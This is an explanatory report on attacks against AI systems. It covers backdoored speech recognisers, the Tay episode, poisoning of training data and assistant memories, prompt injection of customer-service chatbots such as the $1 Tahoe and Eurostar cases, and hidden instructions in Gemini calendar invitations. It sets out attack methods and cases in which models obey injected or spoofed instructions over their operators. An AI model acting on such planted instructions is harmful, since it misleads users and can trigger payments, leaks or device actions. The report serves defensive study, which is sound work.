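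### Disguising the speaker's voice

The other defence was voice anonymisation, which changes how a speaker sounds before the recording reaches the model. One method shifts the frequencies that make a voice distinctive but keeps its rhythm and intonation. It reduced the attack's success rate to between 3% and 13% on Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B. A second method transcribes the speech and generates it again in a different voice, which reduced the rate to below 1%.

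Krčo and colleagues then adapted the attack by adding disguised recordings of the target to the training data. The backdoor responded to 74% to 99% of recordings disguised with the first method, and 53% to 91% with the second. Anonymisation therefore only works against an attacker who has not prepared for it. The results do not show how often the adapted backdoor responded to other people's disguised speech, so the backdoor may have become less selective.

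### Provenance checks

Krčo and colleagues did not test provenance checks, a second recogniser or payment confirmation, so any claim about what these could catch is an inference.

A provenance check establishes where a model came from and whether anyone has changed it. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), published by an industry coalition for AI security, describes how this works. The producer computes a short digital fingerprint of each file in the model and signs the list of fingerprints. The user then recomputes the fingerprints, and any file altered since the signing will not match its entry in the list. This would detect a backdoored copy that an attacker had substituted for a sound model on a download site.

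Signing would not reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when the producer signed it. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee that a model is robust. It also warns that an insider could tamper with the model between training and publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible. Even a model signed straight after training could still contain a backdoor planted during training. Signed records of the training data and of each fine-tuning step would help investigators find the source afterwards. The signature format from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, does not yet include training-data sources, but the group plans to add them.

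### A second recogniser and confirmation of payments

A second recogniser from an unrelated supplier should expose the added payment request, because its transcript would lack that whole sentence. The check fails if both recognisers derive from the same tampered model. A missing "not" would also be harder to catch, since untampered recognisers often disagree about small words. When Krčo and colleagues compared transcripts from two versions of Whisper, the word error rate between them was about 11%. A practical system would have to ignore most differences and stop only for those that change an action, an amount or a recipient. An audio-language model may not produce a transcript to compare, so the second system would have to check the proposed action instead.

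Antipov reports that the researchers advise confirming sensitive actions through an independent channel. A spoken confirmation would not be independent, because the victim's "no" would pass through the same tampered recogniser. If asked on the phone's screen, most people would presumably reject a $5,000 payment they had never mentioned. But confirmation protects only the actions that require it. A doctor's dictated note with a "not" missing would go into the patient's file without a confirmation step.

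## Tay and poisoned memories: conversations that change later answers

The supplier of a speech recogniser can plant a backdoor because it controls the training data. When a chatbot learns from its users, anyone who talks to it supplies some of its training data. Many assistants also save notes about a user between conversations, and these notes affect later answers without changing the model. In both cases, a hostile message can do harm long after the conversation ends.

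The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew within a day. It is an awkward example because most of its notorious tweets probably did not result from anything it learned from conversations.

### Sixteen hours on Twitter

Microsoft launched Tay on March 23 on Twitter and the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. The bot imitated a 19-year-old American girl. According to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*, a Microsoft researcher had said before the launch that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it.

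Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). At 11:00 someone opened a thread about Tay on the anonymous message board 4chan. The board's users taunted the bot for hours, more or less at random, with little lasting effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat any text sent to it after the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. Users then made Tay tweet racist and pro-Nazi statements and shared screenshots.

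Tay signed off shortly after midnight. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), and Microsoft was deleting the worst of them. In its first statement, the company called Tay a "machine learning project" and said some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns". On March 25, Peter Lee, the head of research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that Microsoft had tested Tay with diverse groups of users and built in a lot of filtering, but that some people had exploited a vulnerability in a coordinated attack.

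### Dictation or learning?

When a user gave the command "repeat after me", Tay posted the user's next message word for word. BuzzFeed News describes a user who first tried to get Tay to make an antisemitic remark in ordinary conversation, but Tay declined to comment on such matters. The user then got the remark by using the repeat command, so whatever rule made Tay decline apparently did not cover repeated text.

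Dictation of this kind does not change later answers. In *Repeat After Me* (flyingpenguin, 2016), Davi Ottenheimer reports checking tens of thousands of Tay's tweets and finding that users had dictated almost all the objectionable ones. Ottenheimer published only a small, non-random sample. Thomas first wrote that the dictated text entered Tay's language system and resurfaced in other conversations, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

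Other accounts treat Tay as a clear case of learning. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft's Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says that Tay absorbed the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. PromptRiskDB's *Tay Poisoning*, which reproduces a case record from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, says that users skewed Tay's training data through its repeat function. Neither presents any training records.

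The usual evidence that Tay learned from conversations is a reply that nobody had dictated, given in an unremarkable exchange. Asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". But Thomas points out that text generators often join phrases into grammatical nonsense, and the phrases could have come from data that Microsoft used before the launch. The Verge found that Tay both praised and insulted Caitlyn Jenner, again without dictation, which is hard to explain if trolls had taught it a single view of her.

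A phrase that one user taught Tay and that later turned up in a stranger's conversation would be much better evidence that tweets changed the model. Microsoft's records could settle the matter, but the company has never disclosed whether tweets changed the model during Tay's 16 hours online, how soon they would have done so, or how it selected them. It said only that it had built Tay from filtered public data and material by comedians. It has also not said whether the repeat function was a fixed rule. Thomas believes that programmers had left the function in from older chatbot software, but had no access to Tay's code. On the public evidence, most of the damage came from users telling Tay what to repeat, and the case shows little about how quickly hostile users can retrain a chatbot.

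Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, argue that any software that learns from the public has this kind of weakness, and that its developers should expect it to misbehave. They think people at Microsoft should have checked Tay's tweets before the public saw them. Tay posted 96,000 tweets in 16 hours, or 100 a minute. At ten seconds per tweet, checking them would have taken about 17 people working without a break, which is a lot for an experiment but possible for Microsoft.

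### How one conversation reaches the next

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' answers to a yes-or-no question, and a share q of them answer "yes". If r is the probability that the model gives to "yes", the average loss is

loss = −q × log r − (1 − q) × log(1 − r)

which is lowest when r = q. If 30 out of 100 users lie, the model learns to give the lie a probability of 30%, and the true answer still wins. If the only person who ever raised the subject lied, q is 1 and no honest answer pulls the other way. Real models also learn from similar questions, so the effect is less stark, but an attacker does best with a subject or trigger that honest users never mention.

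Thomas quotes a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after going live. Judging by the logs, the cause was one particularly hateful user. The developer left the bot running, and over the following months it learned from other people and made racist remarks much less often. This is only an anecdote, but it is a better example of a chatbot learning from its users than most of what Tay did.

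Memory does not change the model's parameters. Instead, the assistant's software saves a short note, such as "prefers formal replies", and adds it to the context of later conversations. A false note therefore usually affects only one user's account, whereas poisoned training data can affect everyone who uses the model. The note takes effect as soon as the software saves it, and the user can delete it. Removing a bad conversation from a trained model is harder because its influence is spread over many parameters.

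### Build it, break it, fix it

One way to protect a chatbot that learns from its users is to filter out abusive messages before training. But a filter trained on ordinary abuse may fail against people who are trying to get past it. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues at Facebook tried to train a more robust filter in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019).

The researchers began with a detector trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They then paid online workers to write messages that the detector would pass as safe but that would be unacceptable in a friendly conversation with a new acquaintance. Workers could score up to five points, with two tries for each point. After collecting 1,000 successful messages, the researchers retrained the detector and let the workers attack again.

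The workers' average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. Swear words appeared in less than 3% of the offensive messages that got past a detector, compared with 18% of those that other workers wrote when they had no detector to get past. The attackers also used more negation and figurative language, such as "snakes hiding in the grass".

Dinan and colleagues measured the detectors with the F1 score, which is high only if a detector both catches most offensive messages and raises few false alarms:

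F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

The scores in the table are percentages. The researchers trained each retrained detector on 2,400 additional offensive messages, which they kept separate from the test messages.

| Detector | Wikipedia comments | Ordinary offensive messages | Messages written to beat a detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.3 | 68.1 | 0 |
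| Retrained on ordinary messages | 82.1 | 88.0 | 41.8 |
| Retrained on attacks | 78.0 | 83.7 | 67.6 |

The figure is zero because the researchers kept only messages that the original detector had missed. Training on attacks helped a great deal against similar attacks but reduced accuracy somewhat elsewhere.

It helped less in a fourth round, when the workers attacked by continuing an existing conversation and their average score rose again to 2.89. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless by itself but not in reply to "Should I hurt myself?". A new detector reached an F1 score of 66.4 on such messages when given the whole conversation, compared with 59.0 when given only the last message.

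The limit of two tries also makes the defence look stronger than it is. In the third round, about 18% of individual messages got past the detectors. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone with ten tries would get at least one message through about 87% of the time.

### Separating helpers from trolls

Filtering each message separately takes no account of who sent it. Miller and colleagues suggested that Tay should have weighed the credibility of the people talking to it. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested a version of this idea in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022).

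Their model learned to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels supplied by simulated users. The messages were real, but the researchers invented the users and assigned each about ten messages. Half the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the rest were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main experiment. The researchers limited the training set to 200 messages to make an otherwise easy task difficult.

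To find the trolls, the researchers divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one of them, and used it to predict the labels in the remaining part. They repeated this until every message had a prediction. They could then discard each message whose label differed from its prediction, or discard everything from users with too many such messages. The combined method removed everything from the worst users and only the suspicious messages from the rest.

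Ju and colleagues simulated other trolls, including some who labelled messages at random and some who labelled every message safe. The most troublesome, which they called gaslight trolls, sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all safe. The table shows the final model's error rate on 1,000 correctly labelled messages, with safe and unsafe messages weighted equally.

| Training data | Helpers only | With ordinary trolls | With gaslight trolls |
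|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious messages removed | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users removed | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Combined method | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| All troll data removed, using the true labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method worked well against ordinary trolls. It found 83% of their mislabelled messages, although nearly half of what it discarded was good data. Against gaslight trolls, it did worse than no defence, and none of the methods Ju and colleagues tried beat ordinary training. They suspect this was partly because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same subtle kind. The model that checked the labels had therefore learned about such messages only from the trolls.

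The researchers also ran a test on 527 messages from public conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. Again, considering a user's other messages made it easier to spot bad ones. They did not retrain BlenderBot on the filtered conversations, so the test does not show whether filtering would improve the chatbot.

Both studies predate ChatGPT and used small models, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. The trolls in the second study did not adapt to the defence. A real attacker could behave well most of the time or open a new account for every few messages, leaving little history to judge.

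### "Summarize with AI" links

Attackers who write to an assistant's memory do not have to wait for the model to be retrained. Microsoft (2026) describes companies writing to assistants' memories for advertising, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning.

The method uses links that open an assistant with a request already filled in. When a reader clicks a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page and to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this, it records the company's claim about itself as one of the user's preferences. As with the backdoored recogniser, the false instruction arrives in the user's own message, so marking outside material as data would not stop it.

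Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found at least 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some of the prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. The practice probably spread partly because of free software that adds the buttons to a website and is marketed as a way to get AI assistants to cite the site more often.

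These are counts of attempts. An attempt changes a decision only if someone clicks the link, the assistant saves the note, and the note alters a later answer that the user then follows. Microsoft illustrates the saving step with an invented website, which appears in an assistant's memory after the click. It also invents a story about a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract based on a poisoned recommendation. It does not report how many people clicked the real links, how many memories changed or whether any recommendations changed. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several attacks reported earlier no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

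Summaries of the report omit this distinction. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, misreports the 50 prompts as "over 50 companies" and presents biased recommendations as an established result.

Measuring the effect would require asking an assistant the same questions many times with and without the note:

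effect = share of answers recommending the company with the note − share without it

The comparison matters because an assistant may favour a well-known company anyway. If it recommended the company in 60% of answers without the note and in 65% with it, the note would have raised the rate by only five percentage points.

Microsoft warns that hidden text in documents, emails and web pages can write to an assistant's memory, as buttons can. Researchers have planted false memories in Google's Gemini in a similar way.

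### Protecting what the assistant remembers

Dinan and colleagues' filters looked for offensive language, which a polite sentence praising a software company does not contain. Microsoft says that Copilot blocks known patterns of prompt injection, and it advises security teams to search for links whose prompts contain words such as "remember", "trusted source" or "cite". This search should catch the current buttons, since all the prompts found so far used such words, but a company that knows about it can choose others. Honest requests also use these words, such as a student asking an assistant to remember to cite sources. Microsoft gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate.

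An assistant can limit which sources may write to its memory without having to recognise malicious wording. David C recommends that a model processing a stranger's material should have only the stranger's privileges, and under that rule a website should not be able to edit a user's preferences. An assistant could therefore treat text from a link as the website's until the user has read and sent it. It could also refuse to save anything from that conversation until the user has seen the exact note and separately confirmed it. These measures would be less convenient and would do little for users who approve everything. Microsoft says Copilot separates users' instructions from outside content, but does not explain in the report how this applies to a request filled in by a link.

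Copilot users can also view their saved memories, delete them one by one or switch the feature off. Deleting a false memory should end its influence on new conversations, which makes it easier to fix than poisoned training data. But users have to check for false memories themselves, and Microsoft concedes that many would not know how. They may also mistake a false entry, such as one that calls a health website a good source, for something they once asked the assistant to remember. Entries would be easier to judge if the assistant showed when it had saved each one and which page or link had prompted it.

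Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to justify a suspicious recommendation and give references. The answer may reveal the note, but the note is still in the model's context and can influence the justification too. A better check is to ask again with memory switched off, or in an assistant that has never saved anything about the user.

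## Customer-service chatbots talked out of their role

Most of Tay's worst tweets were text that users had dictated. In December 2023, a visitor used much the same trick to get the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, to "agree" to sell a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. This was direct prompt injection by a user against the company running the chatbot.

### The one-dollar Tahoe

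Fullpath supplied the chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-4. White, a programmer, was looking at cars on the dealership's site when he noticed "powered by ChatGPT" in the chat window. According to an account that the AI Incident Database reproduces, White tested how general the chatbot was by asking it for a Python script, which it wrote. Screenshots spread, and other people joined in. According to Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing*, they got the chatbot to explain the Communist Manifesto. The chatbot also recommended a rival's truck, the Ford F-150.

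Chris Bakke told the chatbot that its objective was to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end each reply by saying it was a legally binding offer. When he offered $1 for the Tahoe, which Fast Company later valued at $76,000, the chatbot accepted, using the words he had given it. Another user, Colin Fraser, pretended to be a manager at the dealership and told the chatbot what deal to offer. The Decoder reports that he got the price of a used Chevrolet Trax reduced from $18,633 to $17,300, with a weekend at a luxury resort included.

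The dealership did not honour the one-dollar offer. Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports that the dealership dropped the chatbot. Motor1 also tried to buy a Bronco for a dollar from other chatbots, but failed.

A company can still be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. Air Canada's chatbot described a refund that did not exist, and a customer bought full-price tickets expecting part of the money back. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Unlike the airline's customer, who believed the offer, Bakke had written the terms himself and can hardly have thought that the dealership meant them.

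### Why a system prompt does not bind

A system prompt that tells a chatbot to discuss only cars makes it less likely to write a Python script but does not rule this out, and a user can add text that makes the script more likely again. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in a model's input marks the developer's instructions as such, so Bakke's words could outweigh the dealership's. By contrast, if an online shop's payment software contains the rule "reject any price below $60,000", the computer compares two numbers, and the result is the same however the buyer phrases the request.

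A system prompt that keeps a chatbot in its role 99 times out of 100 can still fail publicly. If 500 people each try once to talk the chatbot out of its role, about five will succeed, and any of them can post a screenshot.

Fraser's trick exposed a related weakness. The model had no evidence that he was a manager except his own claim. Following a real manager's instructions would have been reasonable, since a manager might well have the authority to lower a price.

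### Eurostar's chatbot checked only the latest message

Eurostar, which runs trains between Britain and continental Europe, had put filters around its chatbot, but Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found them easy to bypass. Willing (2025) quotes Donald's account at length in *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds*.

Eurostar's chatbot kept the conversation history in the customer's browser, which sent all of it to the server with every new message. A filter checked each new message, and the server attached a cryptographic signature to those that passed. The signature was meant to show that a message had passed the filter and had not been changed since. But the server verified only the signature on the latest message, so anyone could edit the earlier messages in their browser and send a harmless new one, and the model would receive the altered history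 as trusted context.

Donald used this to bypass the filter, then used prompt injection to make the chatbot reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. The attack exposed no other customer's data. Like Eurostar's chatbot, eight off-the-shelf chatbot plugins used by more than 1,500 websites fail to verify the chat history they receive from the browser.

The web page and the server each had a problem too. Eurostar had instructed the chatbot to write its answers in HTML, the code used for web pages, so it could include links to help articles. The page displayed this HTML without removing anything dangerous, so a manipulated answer could have contained a false link or a script. In Donald's test, the content was harmless and appeared only in the tester's own chat window.

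The server also failed to validate the identifiers of conversations and messages. These were supposed to be long, practically unguessable codes, but the server also accepted short made-up strings. Donald thought this might allow a worse attack, in which one user's script would reappear in another user's chat. The test did not go that far, and nobody has demonstrated such an attack.

| Finding | Kind of fault | Result in the test |
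|---|---|---|
| Server checked only the latest message | Web flaw | Altered messages reached the model unfiltered |
| Chatbot revealed its system prompt | Model error | Internal instructions leaked, but no customer data |
| Page displayed the chatbot's HTML unchecked | Model error and web flaw | Harmless content in the tester's own window |
| Server accepted invented identifiers | Web flaw | No harm shown |

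Eurostar could fix the web flaws completely with ordinary programming, and would have had to fix them no matter how reliable its chatbot was. But nobody knows how to stop a model from ever repeating its system prompt, so the practical answer is to put nothing secret in the prompt.

A post on mldangelo.pages.dev, by someone who works on a tool for testing chatbots, argues that the findings were mostly expected model behaviour plus one minor web bug. Pen Test Partners had not shown that anyone could access other people's data or take unauthorised actions, and several of the dangers depended on powers the chatbot lacked. The post describes the harm fairly. Eurostar said that customer data was never at risk, according to TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats*, and City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed* adds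 that the chatbot had no connection to customer accounts. But Donald mainly worried about what would happen if Eurostar later gave the same chatbot access to bookings, when an unchecked chat history would matter a great deal.

The same two kinds of fault combined to do more damage at Lenovo. Researchers found they could get Lena, the computer maker's support chatbot, to produce code that the website then ran. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that attackers could have used this to steal session cookies, the small files that keep someone logged in. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw.

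### The blackmail dispute

Eurostar had invited outsiders to report flaws, but it handled this report badly. Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws* dates the first report to 11 June 2025. On 7 July, after weeks without an answer, Pen Test Partners' managing partner, Ken Munro, asked Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn to confirm that the reports had arrived. According to Security.NL's *Kwetsbaarheden in AI-chatbot maakten omzeilen van guardrails mogelijk* ("Vulnerabilities in AI chatbot made it possible to bypass guardrails"), the reply was that some people would see this as blackmail.

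Eurostar had moved to a new reporting page and an outside contractor, and had lost the reports during the change. Donald pointed out that blackmail requires a threat, and that the firm had made none.

Pen Test Partners published its findings on 22 December. Willing writes that the firm confirmed the fixes before publishing, but also quotes Donald as unsure whether Eurostar had "fully fixed every issue". Eurostar has not published a description of the repairs, so the safest reading is that the flaws could no longer be exploited as reported.

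### Support agents that believed the sender line

The Chevrolet and Eurostar chatbots could do little except talk. Many newer support agents can also look up accounts, change details, pay refunds and send email. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty platform Intigriti, examined such agents in a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in 2026. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026) report in *Hacking AI customer service agents* that the work earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends from bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws.

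Several of the agents answered email and took the sender's address as proof of identity, although anyone can forge that address. An agent that relies on it may give a stranger access to the named customer's account and, in some cases, send the stranger a copy of its answer. In one case, the researchers got a chatbot to send a customer a phishing message from the company's real support address, so the customer would have had little reason to doubt it.

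Email authentication checks whether a message comes from a server entitled to send it. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that this does not help if the check and the agent look at different parts of the message, because the check can correctly approve one address while the agent opens the account belonging to another. A similar mismatch worked even when the attacker had logged in as themselves. Two programs interpreted the attacker's unusual email address differently, and the attacker received another customer's profile.

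Neither fault requires much persuasion of the model. A human clerk with the same screen and instructions might have made the same mistakes, because the company provided no reliable way to tell who was writing.

One-time codes gave partial protection. Some agents sent a code to the customer's registered address before changing anything and allowed only a few guesses. But an attacker can keep guessing if the company counts guesses separately for each way of writing an address, or doesn't count them on its telephone line.

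The bounties are good evidence that the companies took these flaws seriously, but they do not show how common the flaws are, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not report how many agents they tried without success. Some of their examples also describe what an agent with certain powers would do, rather than a real payment or leak.

### McDonald's, Chipotle and the trouble with screenshots

In the spring of 2026, people claimed on LinkedIn and Instagram that the customer-service chatbots of McDonald's and Chipotle would write computer code for anyone who asked. They joked that nobody needed to pay for an AI subscription any more. The evidence for the claim about McDonald's is very different from the evidence for the claim about Chipotle.

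There is almost no evidence that users talked McDonald's chatbot out of its role. Fast Company found that the Instagram posts all used the same image as proof. An unnamed source told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no sign of the exploit and that the screenshots and videos were probably fraudulent. An anonymous denial is not strong evidence either, but those making the claim needed to show more than one picture. Repetition has since made the story look better established than it is. *McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026), a page on a security company's site, still presented it as fact after an update in October.

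CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) reported in March that Chipotle's chatbot, Pepper, had answered coding questions. Its source was a LinkedIn post by Nishant Hooda, the head of Docket, which sells tools for testing such chatbots and so benefits from such stories. Chipotle's spokeswoman, Sally Evans, said that the post was "Photoshopped" and that Pepper did not use generative AI and could not code.

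That denial does not fit what developers did next. According to Gizmodo's June article *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*, Maksim Soltan worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server and built a connection that other programs could use. Rob Dezendorf then added Pepper to a popular open-source coding tool and called the result ChipotlAI Max. Chipotle soon changed its system to stop this.

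Pepper probably could write code, at least by June. A program that strangers can download and try is much harder to fake than a screenshot, and a company has no reason to block a coding tool that never worked. Some doubt remains, because Gizmodo's reporter does not describe trying the tool, and Hooda's original image could be fake even if the chatbot could do what it showed.

The harm in such cases is mostly computing costs. A lawyer Gizmodo consulted compared the practice to taking too many free samples at a supermarket. Another legal expert saw more risk in Dezendorf's published guide to doing the same with other companies' chatbots.

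Chatbots can also give strange replies without being attacked. In February 2026, the assistant of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths began talking about its mother. The company traced this to lines its own staff had probably written to make the assistant more personable.

### What people got out of Rufus

Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, has a longer and better-documented history of real failures. In July 2024, *Bad Rufus* (Dror and Lanyado, 2024) followed up a Twitter post and reported that the assistant would answer almost any question. Fast Company quotes the pair in its account of late 2025, which makes the 2024 observation look new. But it also reports later failures. Rufus refused to help a customer find a basic item of clothing, yet listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals and described ways for minors to buy alcohol.

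Researchers at Tenable got Rufus to recommend Pepsi as a "healthier alternative" to Coca-Cola. This is arguably worse for a shopping assistant than writing code, because a customer who asks for advice can't tell that someone has biased the answer.

It is less clear how easily Rufus fails. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Rufus AI shopping assistant can be easily jailbroken* is based on a post from March 2026 that shows Rufus answering a difficult question about robotics. The magazine's own test had less success than the headline suggests. Rufus explained the difference between two types of processor, which a shopper might reasonably ask about, and started an answer about the AI bubble but broke off. All other attempts failed. Users who did get through disagree about which model they reached. Many believe that Rufus runs on Anthropic's Claude, others on Amazon's own Nova.

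### Permission checks outside the model

The most reliable defences limit what a deceived model can do, as NIST and David C advise. For customer accounts, this means ordinary software, rather than the model, verifies the customer's identity and decides what they may do.

When the customer logs in, the server records which account the session belongs to. When the model requests a booking, the software takes the account number from the session and ignores any name or account number in the request. It passes the booking details to the model only after checking that the customer may see them. A customer who gets the chatbot to treat them as someone else therefore still sees only their own bookings.

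Companies often skip this step by giving the assistant one powerful account of its own. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, which Beede presented at DEF CON 34, describes a month-long test in which two workplace assistants acted with the permissions of such an account instead of those of the employee who made the request. David C warned about this "confused deputy" problem.

A support agent should likewise treat the sender's address on an email as an unverified claim. It could answer general questions by email but ask customers to log in before it accesses their account. Limits on guessing one-time codes should apply to each account across chat, email and telephone combined. These measures would be less convenient for customers, and an attacker who has stolen a customer's password would still get in.

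### Server-held history and narrow tools

Eurostar's first flaw disappears if the server stores the conversation itself and accepts only the newest message from the browser. If the browser has to store the history, the server can instead verify each message's signature and its place in the conversation. Both methods stop a user from changing earlier messages, but they don't help if the newest message contains an injection that the filter misses.

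Donald also recommends giving a model only the tools, data and actions that its job requires. The dealership could have let its chatbot read prices from a database but not set them, and had the sales software show any real offer in a separate box on the page. Bakke could still have taken his screenshot, but no customer could have mistaken the chatbot's text for a price quote. The same principle applies to output. A page that displays replies as plain text, and builds links only from an approved list, will not run a script that the model has written.

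Ian Jacobs, an analyst quoted by CX Foundation, advises companies to limit a chatbot's scope in the product and "not just in the prompt". An order-tracking chatbot could offer fixed options and use the language model only to identify which one the customer wants. It then could not return a Python script, but it would also be less helpful with unusual problems.

### Topic filters and their false alarms

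A company that wants a more flexible chatbot can put a filter in front of it to block questions outside its subject. Reddit users believed that Amazon had protected its shopping chatbot, Rufus, with a simple keyword filter, and claimed to have got around it. A restriction can block too much or too little, and Rufus did both when it turned away a shopper asking about clothing and answered a request about chemicals that it should have refused. In 2025, the British bank Virgin Money's chatbot objected to a customer's use of the word "virgin".

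The Rufus, Eurostar and Chipotle cases are single examples, and no account of them gives a detection rate or false positive rate for the filters involved. The best measurements of attacks by people who know the defence are still the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues. Those tests covered research defences, so they do not show how often a shop's filter would wrongly block its customers' requests.

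Even a low false positive rate adds up over a conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent, the chance that it interrupts a customer at least once in ten messages is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

or nearly one conversation in ten. A company may accept that to keep a chatbot away from medical advice. It makes less sense as a way to save the cost of an occasional Python script, for which a limit on the length and number of replies would be cheaper and would bother fewer people.

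### Human approval of offers

A company can require an employee to approve each discount or refund. The workload need not be large if only these cases need approval. If a chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, 2% of them end in an offer, and each decision takes two minutes, approval would take 400 minutes a day, which is less than one person's working day.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show how an attacker can mislead the employee as well. An email can contain two versions of its text, so the employee reads an ordinary request while the agent processes something else. An attacker can also fake an earlier exchange by typing it into a message in the format email programs use for quoted replies. In their example, the support software displays the fake exchange as a real approval from a colleague, and the agent goes ahead with a $4,200 refund. A third method is to post an invented discount code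 in the company's public forum. If the company's software collects forum comments along with official help pages, the agent may later cite the code, and the employee sees a reference that looks like any other internal document.

The employee therefore needs information that did not come through the conversation: the account the customer logged in to, the order and the amount paid, and the exact action the software will take. Earlier approvals should come from the company's own records. An employee who sees only the chatbot's summary and a button relies on the same text that misled the chatbot.

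## Google's Gemini assistants: instructions hidden in invitations and notifications

A personal assistant can read text from strangers, since anyone who knows a user's email address can send them a message or a meeting invitation. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, hid instructions in invitations, emails and shared documents. In their demonstrations, assistants built on Google's Gemini models followed these instructions when the user asked an ordinary question about the day's events. The assistants opened windows, turned on a boiler and started a video call.

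The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to prepare defences, and the team presented the work that August.

### From a meeting title to a command

In Gemini's assistants, a central language model called the orchestrator plans how to meet a request and calls on "agents" for particular services, such as Calendar, Gmail or Google Home. When the user asks what is on today, the Calendar agent fetches the events, and their titles enter the orchestrator's context alongside the user's question. If a title contains an instruction instead of a meeting's name, the orchestrator cannot reliably detect that an outsider wrote it.

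Google had anticipated part of this problem. Only the orchestrator could start an agent, and each agent's own context stayed private, so an instruction that reached the Calendar agent could not switch on the lights from there. But the Calendar agent had to send its output, including the attacker's title, to the orchestrator.

Google's safeguards also kept a hidden instruction from starting an unrelated agent immediately. The researchers therefore delayed the action until the user's next ordinary remark, such as thanking the assistant. The orchestrator then called the Google Home agent, which sent the command to the device as if the owner had asked for it. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) credits the delay technique to Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who first used it against Gemini in February 2024.

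The attacker needs the victim's email address and a way to get the invitation into the calendar. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Google's Andy Wen told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers replied that they had also demonstrated some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles. The known-sender setting also would not stop a colleague, a spouse or a former friend, all of whom Nassi and colleagues consider plausible attackers.

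### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

The researchers sorted their scenarios by how far the attack spreads from the text that started it. Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini tells the user in one conversation, and long-term memory poisoning leaves a false entry in its memory that affects later conversations. In tool misuse, the agent that fetched the hidden text also does the damage, as when the Calendar agent deletes an event. Automatic agent invocation activates a different agent, such as Google Home. Automatic app invocation opens another app on an Android phone, and that app may have permissions that Gemini lacks.

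The table gives the researchers' risk ratings before any new defences and their estimates of what would remain with the defences they proposed.

| Class | Scenario | Risk before | Estimated risk after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive replies | High | Low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Spam | Medium | Very low |
| Short-term context poisoning | Phishing | Very high | Medium |
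| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Medium | Very low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic agent invocation | Turning on a boiler | High | Low |
| Automatic agent invocation | Switching lights | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Medium | Very low |
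| Automatic app invocation | Finding the user's location | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | Streaming video of the user over Zoom | Critical | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Stealing meeting details | Very high | Medium |
| Automatic app invocation | Stealing emails | Critical | Medium |
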